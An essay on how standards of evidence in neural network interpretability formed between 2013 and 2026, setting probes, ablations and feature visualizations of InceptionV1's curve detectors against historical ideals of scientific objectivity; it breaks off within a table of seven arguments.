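# How standards of evidence in neural network interpretability formed and changed, 2013 to 2026

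## What interpretability researchers claim about a network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. A neural network is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers set by a training procedure, and only to a small degree from rules written by a programmer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. Anyone with the file can list every number in a trained network, but researchers have disagreed since the early 2010s about what would count as an explanation of those numbers.

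That disagreement is partly about methods. It also arises because a claim such as "this neuron detects curves" can mean several different things, and evidence that settles one of them may not settle the others.

### The parts of a network

The smallest unit is the *neuron*. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes on the total. In many networks a negative total becomes zero, so that

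activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the constant. Training sets the weights and the constant, which then stay fixed. The output, called the *activation*, changes with every input, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation rises above zero. Neurons sit in *layers*. The first layer receives the raw data, and each later layer receives the activations of earlier ones.

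The activations of one layer, listed in order, give a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis per neuron. A *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, say 0.8 of one neuron and 0.6 of another. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one axis. Researchers care about directions because many neurons are hard to interpret alone. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one that fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and researchers often suspect that the meaningful unit in these cases is a direction across several neurons.

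A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers think a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve. Researchers use the word loosely. Olah and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns the input into a single number, so every neuron is a feature, and whether it is meaningful is a separate claim. Barez and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which the activation must both predict a concept and causally affect behavior connected with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a region of activation space with a certain kind of geometry, and leaves it to experiments to establish whether the region means anything. The statement "the network has a curve feature" may therefore assert almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on the writer's definition. A *circuit* is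 a set of connected components that researchers think carry out one computation together.

Two kinds of network matter most. An *image classifier* assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. The most closely studied example is InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014 trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. It applies each neuron at every position in the picture, so each neuron produces a grid of activations, one for each patch. A *language model* takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention heads move information between positions, and blocks of ordinary neurons transform it within each position. Nothing in the design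 singles out individual axes of the list, so there is little reason to expect any one axis to mean something. Research on language models has therefore tended to study directions.

### Five claims about one neuron

InceptionV1 contains a neuron with the label 3b:379. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, spent months on this neuron and nine relatives in the same layer, and concluded that each detects curves of a particular orientation. In rising order of strength, someone who says that 3b:379 detects curves might mean any of the following:

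1. The neuron responds to curves.
2. An observer can read information about curves from the neuron.
3. The network uses that information.
4. The neuron plays a stated role in a computation.
5. The account leaves out nothing important.

Several of these distinctions are older than the field. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, trace them to neuroscience, where researchers learned over decades to distinguish between the information brain tissue carries, the information the brain uses, and the tissue's function.

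The first level of claim, **response**, concerns only the path from the image to the neuron. The claim is that curves of the right orientation make the neuron fire, while blank walls or sharp corners make it fire weakly or not at all. It is false if drawn curves don't make the neuron fire, or if the neuron is responding to something that merely accompanies curves in photographs. The second possibility is a real risk, because many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. Testing the neuron on a bare arc against a plain background can distinguish a curve detector from a clock detector, which photographs alone may not do.

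Cammarata and colleagues divide even this modest claim into causality (the curve itself excites the neuron), generality (it does so across sizes, colors and textures), purity (the neuron has no meaningful second function) and family (the neurons together cover every orientation). Purity is by far the most demanding, since it rules out everything else the neuron might respond to, and it goes part of the way towards the completeness claim at level five.

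A neuron's response to a feature does not guarantee that the feature is readable from the neuron, because reading it means inferring what is in the image from the activation. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one patch in 100 contains a clear curve, and that a neuron fires at 90% of those patches and at 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 patches, it fires at 90 with curves and 495 without, so an observer who infers a curve whenever the neuron fires will be right about 15% of the time. The neuron does respond to curves, but its firing alone is a poor guide to whether one is there. The strength of the firing may help, but researchers would have to establish that separately.

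Researchers usually test the second level of claim, readability, with a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the input from activations. Joshi and colleagues write the claim as p(y | h) ≠ p(y), meaning that knowing the activation h changes the probability of the property y. If a probe for curves does no better on new images than a guess from the overall frequency of curves, that is evidence against the claim, at least for probes of that kind. It would be little evidence about the rest of the layer. Hu and colleagues point to the prefrontal cortex, where experimenters could still decode which task an animal was performing after they excluded every individually selective neuron from the analysis.

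A successful probe also cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Whatever a layer holds about curves was already present in the pixels, so a powerful enough probe could find curves in the raw image before the network had processed it. Information may also pass through a layer or go unused. Hu and colleagues report that experimenters can decode an object's category from large parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorize the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require. Joshi and colleagues give a more practical example, a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe might predict refusal from the activations of one layer, but some other concept in an earlier layer might cause both those activations and the refusal. The activations would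 then predict the refusal without causing it.

**Level three: use.** To say that the network uses the neuron is to say what would happen if the neuron's activation were different, so someone has to make it different. Researchers set it to zero, which they call *ablation*, or copy in a value from another image, which they call *activation patching*. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the result as an indirect effect:

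IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the image, m is some measure of the output such as the probability of "car wheel", z₁ is the neuron's natural activation and z₂ is the substitute. The word "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposed. Showing the network a drawn arc is also an intervention, but on the image, so it reveals what activates the neuron but not what effects the neuron has.

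If the difference were zero for every image and every substitute value, the network would not be using the neuron. Checking the outgoing weights can sometimes settle this faster, since a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero affects nothing. In practice, researchers test a limited set of images and one or two substitute values, so a null result is hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on language models in which later components partly made up for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varied from input to input. A null result can therefore mean either that the network does not use a component or that other components compensate for its loss.

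A large effect shows that the component matters, but not what it does. Removing 3b:379 might lower the score for car wheels because later neurons build circles out of the arcs it detects, because it normally holds down the score of a rival category, or because the substitute value creates a combination of activations that no photograph would produce. Songbird researchers met the same problem. Hu and colleagues describe a region of the zebra finch brain whose sudden silencing disrupts song at once, although birds with permanent damage there recover after a while. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits further along. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues allow the experimenter to claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new attempts to get around refusal.

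A fourth-level claim states a component's role: what activates it, what effects it has downstream, and what operation connects the two. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) separates explanations of what activates a component from explanations of its downstream effects. Olah and colleagues propose a role for the curve neurons. Smaller curve detectors in the previous layer excite a curve neuron when they lie along its arc in a matching orientation and inhibit it when they point the opposite way. Later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces then use the curve neuron's output.

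A claim this specific is easier to disprove, which is a large part of its value. Olah and colleagues argue that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. For example, deleting the connections from detectors along the left half of the arc should make the neuron insensitive to the left half of a curve, and the claim is wrong if the neuron responds as it did before.

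Researchers can also test a description of a network by building a copy from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the ideas they had extracted from InceptionV1 to build artificial curve neurons from scratch, and these approximated the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter put the handmade network at around 50,000 parameters and added that it did not handle colors and textures as the original did. The copy is good evidence that the described algorithm can find curves. Alone, it is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 runs that algorithm, because two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations, so researchers still need to compare the weights. The trouble with colors and textures also suggests that the description missed something.

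**The fifth level is completeness.** An account can be incomplete about the neuron itself or about the rest of the network. On the neuron, Olah and colleagues concede that their tests do not fully exclude a rare second kind of stimulus, and that many of the smaller weights leading into the curve detectors have no known function. On the rest of the network, Cammarata and colleagues noticed that the ten curve neurons did not cover all orientations evenly, and attributed the gaps partly to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations at once. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same layer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. In several of the gaps, Gorton found curve detectors that no single neuron had revealed. One of the two-orientation neurons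 split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature. Gorton calls this a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey, but one good example is enough to refute a claim of completeness. The neuron-by-neuron studies' findings about 3b:379 could all still hold, but their list of neurons was not a full list of curve detectors.

A correct description of each part's role can also miss how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in mice in which researchers silenced a movement-planning area in one half of the brain, and its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity did not recover in this way. This suggested that each half could restore the other, which the researchers could not have learned by studying one half alone.

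One way researchers measure completeness is to leave the proposed circuit unchanged, replace everything outside it with activations from an altered input, and see how much of the behavior survives. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behavior. Whether the rest matters depends on what the account is for, and no finite set of test images can show that the account leaves nothing out.

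Published papers seldom state which of these claims they are making or what the claim depends on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers, several of them among the best known in the field. None had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, such as the assumption that the chosen components account for every causal pathway. Five presented a performance score as causal support without stating such assumptions separately, and three more partly did so. The other two, which distinguished the score from the assumptions, were both critiques of existing methods. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the practice is across the field. Their larger check of 30 papers is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the coders worked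 from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention a section on assumptions.

### From 2013 to 2026

The dates when each kind of evidence became expected are approximate, because most practices existed for some years before reviewers began to ask for them. In 2013 and 2014 the normal evidence was a picture, either of what activates a neuron or, in a *saliency map*, of the input regions said to matter most to the output. Probes spread from about 2015 and were popular until 2019, partly because nobody could inspect the new large language models neuron by neuron. Control experiments followed from 2018, after researchers found that some saliency methods gave much the same map whatever the network's weights were. Interventions had appeared by 2017 and 2018. Mueller and colleagues date their wider popularity to 2020, and by 2023 they were standard in work on circuits. Sparse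 autoencoders then produced millions of features, far more than anyone could check by eye, and benchmarks, including tests on networks whose workings were known in advance, became more important between 2023 and 2025. In 2025 a growing group of researchers began to ask for proof of practical use, and Barez and colleagues now ask whether simpler methods would have worked as well. The older kinds of evidence stayed in use throughout. Gorton, working with a sparse autoencoder in 2024, still judged its features mainly by looking at generated images and at photographs that activated them.

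## How ideals of objectivity shaped scientific images

Scientists disagreed about what a picture can prove long before anyone trained a neural network. The best-known history of that disagreement is *The Image of Objectivity* (1992), by the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, which they expanded into a book, *Objectivity* (2007). They argue that scientists have followed several ideals of what a good image is, and that objectivity in roughly the modern sense is only one of these and dates from the mid-nineteenth century. They also argue that objectivity differs from accuracy, since scientists have sometimes knowingly published a less accurate picture in order to be more objective.

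Most of Daston and Galison's evidence comes from scientific atlases, which are books of carefully chosen images of subjects such as bones, clouds, crystals and X-rays. Galison told Pleshkov and Surman, in *Objectivity and Beyond*, that he had found atlases of particle tracks whose opening pages credited medical doctors. This puzzled him because physicists don't normally acknowledge learning from doctors. He went to the basement of Stanford's medical library and found thousands more atlases, and he and Daston eventually worked from two or three thousand of them.

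No two livers are alike, so anatomists need a standard example, such as an atlas plate, to make general claims about livers. Daston and Galison call such a standard a *working object*, meaning a manageable stand-in for some part of nature that a whole discipline shares. Type specimens in museums and laboratory processes can also be working objects. Working objects come before theories because researchers need them to form concepts. An anatomist with a plate of a typical liver can judge another liver diseased, and a colleague elsewhere can use the same plate to dispute that judgment.

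Atlases also train observers. A 1941 atlas of electroencephalograms, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity, was meant to teach readers to see at a glance what had taken others many hours to find. In particle physics, the staff who scanned photographs of particle tracks studied atlases of every known kind of event so that they would notice an unknown one. Something outside the normal range suggests disease to a doctor and a possible discovery to a physicist. In both fields, whoever chooses the pictures has a good deal of influence over what later observers treat as normal.

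### Three ideals and the errors they guard against

Scientists' ideals for choosing illustrations changed over time. In *Epistemic Virtues*, Galison (2019) links each change to a fear about how knowledge might go wrong. He dates the oldest ideal to about 1730–1830, though he calls such dates arbitrary and overly precise.

Under the ideal of *truth-to-nature*, a scientific image shows the perfected type behind imperfect specimens. Bernhard Siegfried Albinus, professor of anatomy at Leiden, followed this ideal in his 1747 atlas of the human skeleton and muscles. For accuracy, he cleaned and reassembled a skeleton, then checked the position of its bones against a very thin man who stood naked beside it. To get the proportions right, he set up two grids, one 4 feet from the skeleton and the other 40 feet away, and had his artist copy the view square by square onto a plate with matching lines.

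Albinus then altered the result. He had already chosen a well-proportioned male skeleton without visible defects, but he had its remaining imperfections "mended in the figure". He thought that he was drawing *the* human skeleton, and that the bones in his room only approximated it. He feared mistaking the accidents of one specimen for nature itself. Avoiding that error took long experience and, his contemporaries thought, something close to genius, so the ideal required a sage to tell the artist what to draw.

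Nobody can tell from the plate which parts Albinus corrected. His taste also influenced the skeleton he presented as the type. He wanted bones that were elegant but not "juvenile or feminine", and he assumed that a perfect skeleton was male. According to Galison, relying on personal judgment in this way became a serious problem in the nineteenth century, when there were many more scientists, each drawing what he thought ought to be there, and their drawings began to conflict.

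Scientists also began to distrust themselves. Shah (2017), in *Who is the Scientist-Subject?*, retells a case that opens Daston and Galison's book. The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent about two decades drawing the splashes of liquid drops as beautifully symmetrical. When he finally photographed the splashes, they were irregular. It disturbed him most that he had seen many irregular splashes over the years and had passed over them as defective, keeping the symmetrical ones for his collection.

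The response was *mechanical objectivity*, the ideal that scientists should produce images by a fixed procedure and hold back their own judgment. Galison (2014), in *Scientific Forms of Sight*, gives the example of Otto Funke, a German physiologist who drew crystals of blood and other bodily fluids as they appeared under his microscope. Funke knew that the lens added a false yellow tint at the edge of the field of view, but he drew it anyway because he had undertaken to record what he saw, "even the deceptions". Albinus would have thought this absurd, but a scientist who leaves out a false color is already using his own judgment about what to omit, and he may next omit a detail that contradicts his theory.

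Under this ideal of objectivity, scientists were supposed to be patient and self-restrained, and they took the machine as a model because it has no theories that could bias its work. They accepted flaws in their images for the sake of objectivity. In a 1927 atlas of tissue sections, Erwin Christeller left the torn edges of his samples in the pictures. He conceded that drawings often had advantages over photographs, whose colors were crude, but he considered photographs far superior as proof.

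Daston and Galison reject the idea that the camera caused all this. They have good counterexamples, which show that the same instrument can serve quite different ideals. William Cheselden drew skeletons with a camera obscura in 1733 and corrected their cracks afterwards. In the 1870s Francis Galton used photography to produce a type by exposing one plate to the portraits of several criminals in turn. The resulting face was not that of any real person, but Galton praised its mechanical precision.

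Mechanical objectivity moved judgment to the reader and to the setup of the equipment without eliminating it. If an author refused to pick a typical specimen, readers had to work out what was normal from a collection of individual ones. Rudolf Grashey, who published X-ray atlases from 1905, included rare but healthy variants to mark the limits of the normal, so that doctors would not mistake them for disease, but no set of plates could cover every healthy variant. X-ray images also changed with the position of the tube, the plate and the patient. American surgeons worried about this because juries in malpractice cases tended to believe photographs, and one New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to confirm how the operator had placed the equipment.

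By the mid-twentieth century many scientists had come to see expert interpretation of images as a virtue. Under this ideal, called *trained judgment*, an expert interprets or edits an image to separate real effects from artefacts. The radiologists Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, in their 1960s atlas of the skull, argued that the natural was the enemy of the realistic. An X-ray that shows everything as it appears may hide a critical lesion, so someone who knows what a lesion looks like has to bring it out. Robert Howard and colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic fields, likewise said openly that a certain subjectivity was necessary, because the raw output was too distorted to use. Scientists who relied on trained judgment worried about mistaking artefacts for real effects and about missing real effects in the clutter.

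Galison points out an important difference between this ideal and Albinus's: Schwartz and Golthamer wanted to find the tumor in one particular skull, not to show the perfect form of a tumor. The ideal also depends on expertise, which can be taught. The electroencephalographers offered to train readers to tell different kinds of seizure apart in a course of several weeks, and Galison says that this made their judgments repeatable. Repeatability is useful because two graduates of the course can compare their readings of the same recording, but it doesn't show that they are right, since they may have learned the same mistake.

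These ideals sometimes coexisted uneasily in one field. Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal shared the 1906 Nobel Prize for their work on the nervous system, although Golgi believed that the brain was one connected net and Cajal believed that it consisted of nearly independent cells. In Galison's account, Golgi showed pictures at the ceremony that he described as prepared according to nature but less complicated than nature, even "semi-schematic", and Cajal was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat. Galison reads the scene as a clash between truth-to-nature and mechanical objectivity.

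Cajal was right about the cells, but the episode is weaker evidence for the scheme than it seems, because the two men held rival theories. Cajal may have objected to the theory in the pictures as much as to how Golgi made them. The American neurologist M. Allen Starr is a clearer example. In 1896 he published photographs of nerve cells, arguing that all drawings "involve a personal element of interpretation". He also wrote that Golgi's method had shown each cell to be a separate entity, the opposite of what Golgi concluded.

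### Objections to the scheme

Daston and Galison claim that objectivity has a history, but they deny that this means objectivity does not exist, as many early critics thought. They seem right, since a standard can originate at a particular time and still be a good one. People often ask Galison whether he means that Newton was not objective. He answers that Newton sought universality and quantification, and was not mainly worried about projecting a pet theory onto the data.

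The division into periods is easier to criticize. Daston concedes that the 1992 article presented the ideals as if each one replaced the last, and some of Daston and Galison's own examples fit that sequence poorly. William Hunter's 1774 atlas of the pregnant womb showed individual bodies, and he said that he had drawn them exactly as he saw them, decades before Funke. Daston and Galison reply that Hunter did so for elegance, not because he distrusted his own judgment. Truth-to-nature also remains in use. A 2008 review of the book in American Scientist points out that field guides to birds and plants still show a composite of the species.

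Daston and Galison concluded that the ideals accumulate, a view Daston told Pleshkov and Surman they reached while writing the book. She said scientists now have a repertoire of ideals from which they choose in hard cases. Galison's example is the first image of a black hole, which the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration released in April 2019 after about a year of debate over whether it was objective. Expert groups used their best judgment to say what the image looked like. A computer program picked imaging settings, which the team tested on synthetic pictures. The team then averaged the different groups' images into a kind of ideal image. They also dropped one antenna after another from the data to see whether the ring was still there. This example illustrates the view well but is not independent evidence for it, because Galison belonged to the collaboration and its members discussed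 the problem in the book's own terms.

Accumulation also makes the theory harder to refute, because if any ideal can turn up in any later period, the theory rules out much less than it did in 1992. It still covers the order in which the ideals first appeared and what happens when they conflict. Galison (2015) writes that precision, reproducibility, accuracy and even truth could conflict with the ambition to hold oneself back. When scientists accepted a blurry black-and-white photograph in place of an artist's color and depth of field, for example, he and Daston inferred what the scientists valued most from what they were willing to give up. Others can apply this method to other fields.

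Several reviewers also asked whether Daston and Galison's claim that fear drives epistemology turns the history of standards into a history of scientists' emotions. Daston and Galison replied that the fear is collective and a reasonable response to real obstacles. Shah is not persuaded, and further objects that their portrait of the scientist mistakes how scientists appeared for what they were. This second objection seems more damaging, because authors use an atlas preface to present themselves to readers. A preface that promises self-restraint is good evidence that readers admired self-restraint, but much weaker evidence of what went on in the laboratory.

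Scientists may also have taken up restraint partly because it led to discoveries. Pickstone (2009), in *The disunities of representation*, notes that checking accounts against accurate measurements became a recognized way for chemists and physicists to find "residuals", the small discrepancies left over. If so, the moral language accompanied a method that worked. The philosopher Ian Hacking (2015), in *Let's not talk about objectivity*, would drop the abstract noun. He thinks the adjective "objective" is the useful word, and that it works negatively, in particular situations. On that point he is closer to Daston and Galison than his title suggests, since they too define each form of objectivity by the kind of subjectivity it opposes.

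### Counting, trust and intervention

According to the American Scientist review, a large omission is that scientists have also sought objectivity through statistics, without pictures. Galison had written about this himself in *Image and Logic* (1997), where he divided the experimenters of particle physics into two traditions, one using machines that make images and the other using machines that count. Physicists in the image tradition used cloud chambers and bubble chambers, and hoped for a "golden event", a single photograph clear enough to convince colleagues that a new particle existed. Carl Anderson's 1932 photograph of a positron is a famous example. Physicists in the counting tradition used Geiger counters and similar devices, which recorded little about any one event but could register many.

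Each side had a reasonable objection to the other's evidence. Researchers who used counters argued that a single strange event could be due to chance, so they wanted to know how often an event occurred and how often chance would produce something like it. Those who made images replied that a counter registers only what its builders designed it to register, whereas a photograph may show something nobody expected. Later detectors combined the approaches by building pictures electronically from large numbers of signals.

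In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), Theodore Porter asked why people outside a science believe its numbers. He argued that experts turn to strict quantitative rules when their own position is weak or when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed uniform methods of cost–benefit analysis as it came under attack from railroads, electric utilities and rival agencies. French state engineers, who had more prestige and faced less outside interference, could rely more on their own discretion. British actuaries in the nineteenth century resisted fixed rules and asked Parliament to trust their judgment as gentlemen.

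If Porter is right, a number's wide use is not in itself evidence that the number is accurate. Outsiders can check whether an engineer followed the rule, which is valuable, but a bad rule will mislead everyone who follows it. Health research may be a current example. *The eye of the beholder*, a study of how public health researchers interpret statistical results, describes null hypothesis significance testing as a mechanistic procedure that removes expert judgment from inference. The procedure dominates the field despite long criticism, and attempts to replace it have mostly failed.

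In his earlier book, *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Hacking raised a different problem with pictures, that looking alone gives poor grounds for belief. He said he came to believe in electrons when he learned that physicists were spraying them onto a small niobium ball to change its charge. He argued that being able to use a thing to produce effects elsewhere gives experimenters better reason to think it exists than any observation or theory could. Similarly, he argued that biologists trust what they see through a microscope partly because they can do things to it, such as injecting fluid into a cell and watching the cell change.

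He also argued that some images can be trusted. Technicians can draw a labeled grid, shrink it photographically until it is too small to see, and make a metal copy at that size. Several kinds of microscope, which work on different physical principles, all show the same grid with the same labels. It would be a remarkable coincidence if they all had the same fault, and people know what the grid should look like because they made it.

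Hacking argued that intervention supports belief in the electron but not in every theory about electrons, since physicists with quite different theories can use the same electron gun. Similarly, an intervention can support the claim that a network uses a curve neuron without establishing that the neuron plays a particular role.

### A hypothesis about interpretability

Interpretability researchers also make pictures and measurements of things that nobody can see directly, so they may have faced similar choices. One possible hypothesis is that their practices correspond to the older ones as follows.

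*Feature visualization*, in which an optimization procedure generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, is closest to truth-to-nature. The image is supposed to show the pattern underlying all the photographs that activate that part, much as Albinus's plate was supposed to show the form underlying all skeletons. The match is imperfect because a program makes the image, and Galton's composite criminal may be the better comparison. An *exemplar*, meaning a single picture, neuron or circuit that researchers show as typical of a wider class, depends on an experienced person's choice, as Albinus's plate did.

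Saliency maps fit mechanical objectivity, since the researcher applies the same formula to every input and does not retouch the result. Their typical failure should therefore be the one Funke accepted, faithfully recording an artifact of the instrument. Researchers who read through the inputs that activate a feature in order to name it are using trained judgment, so it is fair to ask what training they have that corresponds to the electroencephalographers' course. Probe accuracies and benchmark scores belong with the output of the counting machines. Ablation and activation patching provide Hacking's kind of evidence, which comes from intervening on the thing being studied.

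Resemblances like these are easy to find, and they don't explain why any kind of evidence persuaded anyone. The hypothesis is worth testing only if it can fail, and a good first test is Daston and Galison's question about what people were willing to give up. If the researchers who published generated images were already giving up clarity to keep their own choices out of the images, the comparison with Albinus is wrong. Control experiments may have spread simply because some methods had failed in practice, which would favor Pickstone's more mundane explanation. Porter's argument would explain little if researchers demanded benchmarks from one another before any outsider asked for them.

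## Pictures of what a neuron responds to

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can collect the real images that excite it most, or have a program generate an image that excites it even more. Both kinds of picture support the weakest of the five claims about neuron 3b:379, that it responds to curves. In the early 2010s, such pictures were also the main reason to think that single neurons meant anything. They are stronger evidence when their content depends more on the neuron and less on the choices of the person who made them.

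### How researchers make the pictures

Collecting real images is simple. The researcher runs the network on a large set of images that it was not trained on, records the neuron's activation for each, and prints the few with the highest activations. Researchers call these *dataset examples*. Their main weakness is that a viewer may notice the wrong property, which could make 3b:379 look like a clock detector.

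Generating an image takes more work. The method, called *activation maximization*, dates from 2009 and starts from random noise. For every pixel, a program calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the neuron's activation, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 such steps. In most versions the program looks for

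x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

where x is an image, a(x) is the neuron's activation, and R(x) is a penalty, called a *regularizer*, that is larger for images that look less natural. The number λ sets how much activation the researcher will give up for a more natural picture.

Without the regularizer, when λ is zero, the program usually produces high-frequency noise that excites the neuron strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Suppose a noisy image gives an activation of 100 and has a penalty of 90, while an image of a curve gives 60 and has a penalty of 20. The program prefers the noise if λ is zero and the curve if λ is above about 0.57. Both images excite the neuron, but the researcher's choice of λ determines which one the reader sees.

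Some regularizers penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages genuine edges. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert regularized without a penalty by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up. The strongest kind of regularizer uses a second network that has learned to produce realistic images, and limits the search to images that network can make. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study and which from the second one. They also had the program take its steps in frequencies and uncorrelated colors instead of raw pixels. This improved the pictures a lot, but the researchers could not tell whether it had only sped up the search or had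 also changed which picture it found.

Daston and Galison's question was what people were willing to give up, and here the answer is fairly clear. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced new regularizers because earlier ones had produced less recognizable images. Otto Funke, who drew the false yellow tint of his microscope lens, would presumably have printed the noise. Generated images therefore served truth-to-nature, while a fixed rule such as "print the nine strongest photographs" served mechanical objectivity. The comparison with Albinus has a limit, though, since Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert applied one procedure throughout and published a picture for every channel of InceptionV1. (A channel is one neuron applied at every position in the image.)

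The number of examples also matters. Photographs can cover a neuron's whole range of activations, whereas a simple search generates one extreme case. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the generated image contained two eyes and some downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once and added a term that favored differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. The photographs broadly supported this guess, and they included one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. However, the extra term can introduce unrelated objects, including eyes.

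For some neurons, starting the search from different points doesn't give a clearer picture. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a neuron for which the search often produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, regardless of where it started. The hybrid is therefore less likely to be an accident of the starting point, but it's still unclear what the neuron represents.

### The cat neuron and the random direction

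The best-known picture of this kind shows a cat's face. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. They then searched the network for neurons that distinguished faces, human bodies or cats from other things.

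Le and colleagues also measured how well single neurons classified images. On a test set of 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 other images, the best neuron was right about 75% of the time. Answering "not a cat" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the best neuron in the same network with random weights scored 66%. Training had therefore improved accuracy, but the picture of the "cat neuron" gives no indication that it misclassified a quarter of the images. For the face neuron, which scored 81.7%, they also retrained the network without any images in which a face detector had found a face. The best score fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of a simple template taken from the training images. These were good controls, but Le and colleagues did not apply them to the pictures.

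Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, improved on plain photographs by tracing activations back to the pixels. They showed the network an image, set every activation in a layer to zero except the one of interest, and ran the layers in reverse. Where the network had kept only the largest value in each small region, they put that value back in its recorded position. The result resembles a fragment of the original photograph in which the parts that contributed most stand out. They did this for a random selection of channels, using the nine images that activated each channel most strongly. Selecting channels at random guards against showing only the attractive ones.

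In one case the nine photographs seemed to have little in common until the reconstructions showed that they shared grass in the background. The pictures also showed that the first layer of a leading classifier captured very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that its second layer contained artifacts from sampling the image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus made the first-layer filters smaller and spaced them more closely, and the network became more accurate. This improvement is better evidence than the look of the pictures, because the change could have failed to help.

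To check the reconstructions, the researchers moved a gray square across three test images. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure shown in its reconstruction. However, in a photograph of a car, the channel with the strongest activity responded to the lettering on the car, while the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. An accurate picture of what excites part of a network can therefore still mislead someone about why the network gave its answer.

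A month later, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave a more basic warning that single neurons might not be special. The usual method finds the images x with the largest value of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where φ(x) is the list of activations in the layer and eᵢ picks out neuron i. They replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which mixes many neurons together. They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The images that scored highest on a random direction shared a theme, just as the images for single neurons did. For example, one random direction seemed to respond to a loop at the lower left of a digit.

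Szegedy and colleagues concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. Another explanation for their result is that people can find a theme in almost any row of images that a network treats as similar. They judged the rows by eye and knew which came from random directions, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) replaced visual judgment with a score for how well a neuron's activity overlaps with labeled concepts. Randomly rotating the axes of AlexNet's activation space lowered the scores significantly, so single neurons matched human concepts better than random mixtures of neurons did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who hand-picked the random directions they printed, also found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons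 did. The strong claim of 2013 was therefore wrong. The warning about method still holds, because a row of images with a clear theme can't show that a neuron is special if random directions often produce such rows too.

### Seven arguments for a curve detector

By 2020 the researchers who relied most on pictures also used other kinds of evidence. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, gives seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves.

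| Argument | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Generated images that excite the neuron | Picture |
| Dataset examples | Collected photographs that excite it strongly or moderately | Picture |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves, lines and corners and recorded the activations | Measurement |
| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs and recorded which neuron fired at each angle | Measurement |
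| Feature implementation | Read an algorithm from the incoming weights | Weights, displayed as a picture |
| Feature use | Checked which later neurons use the output | Weights, plus labels for later neurons |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights by hand and compared the results | Reconstruction |

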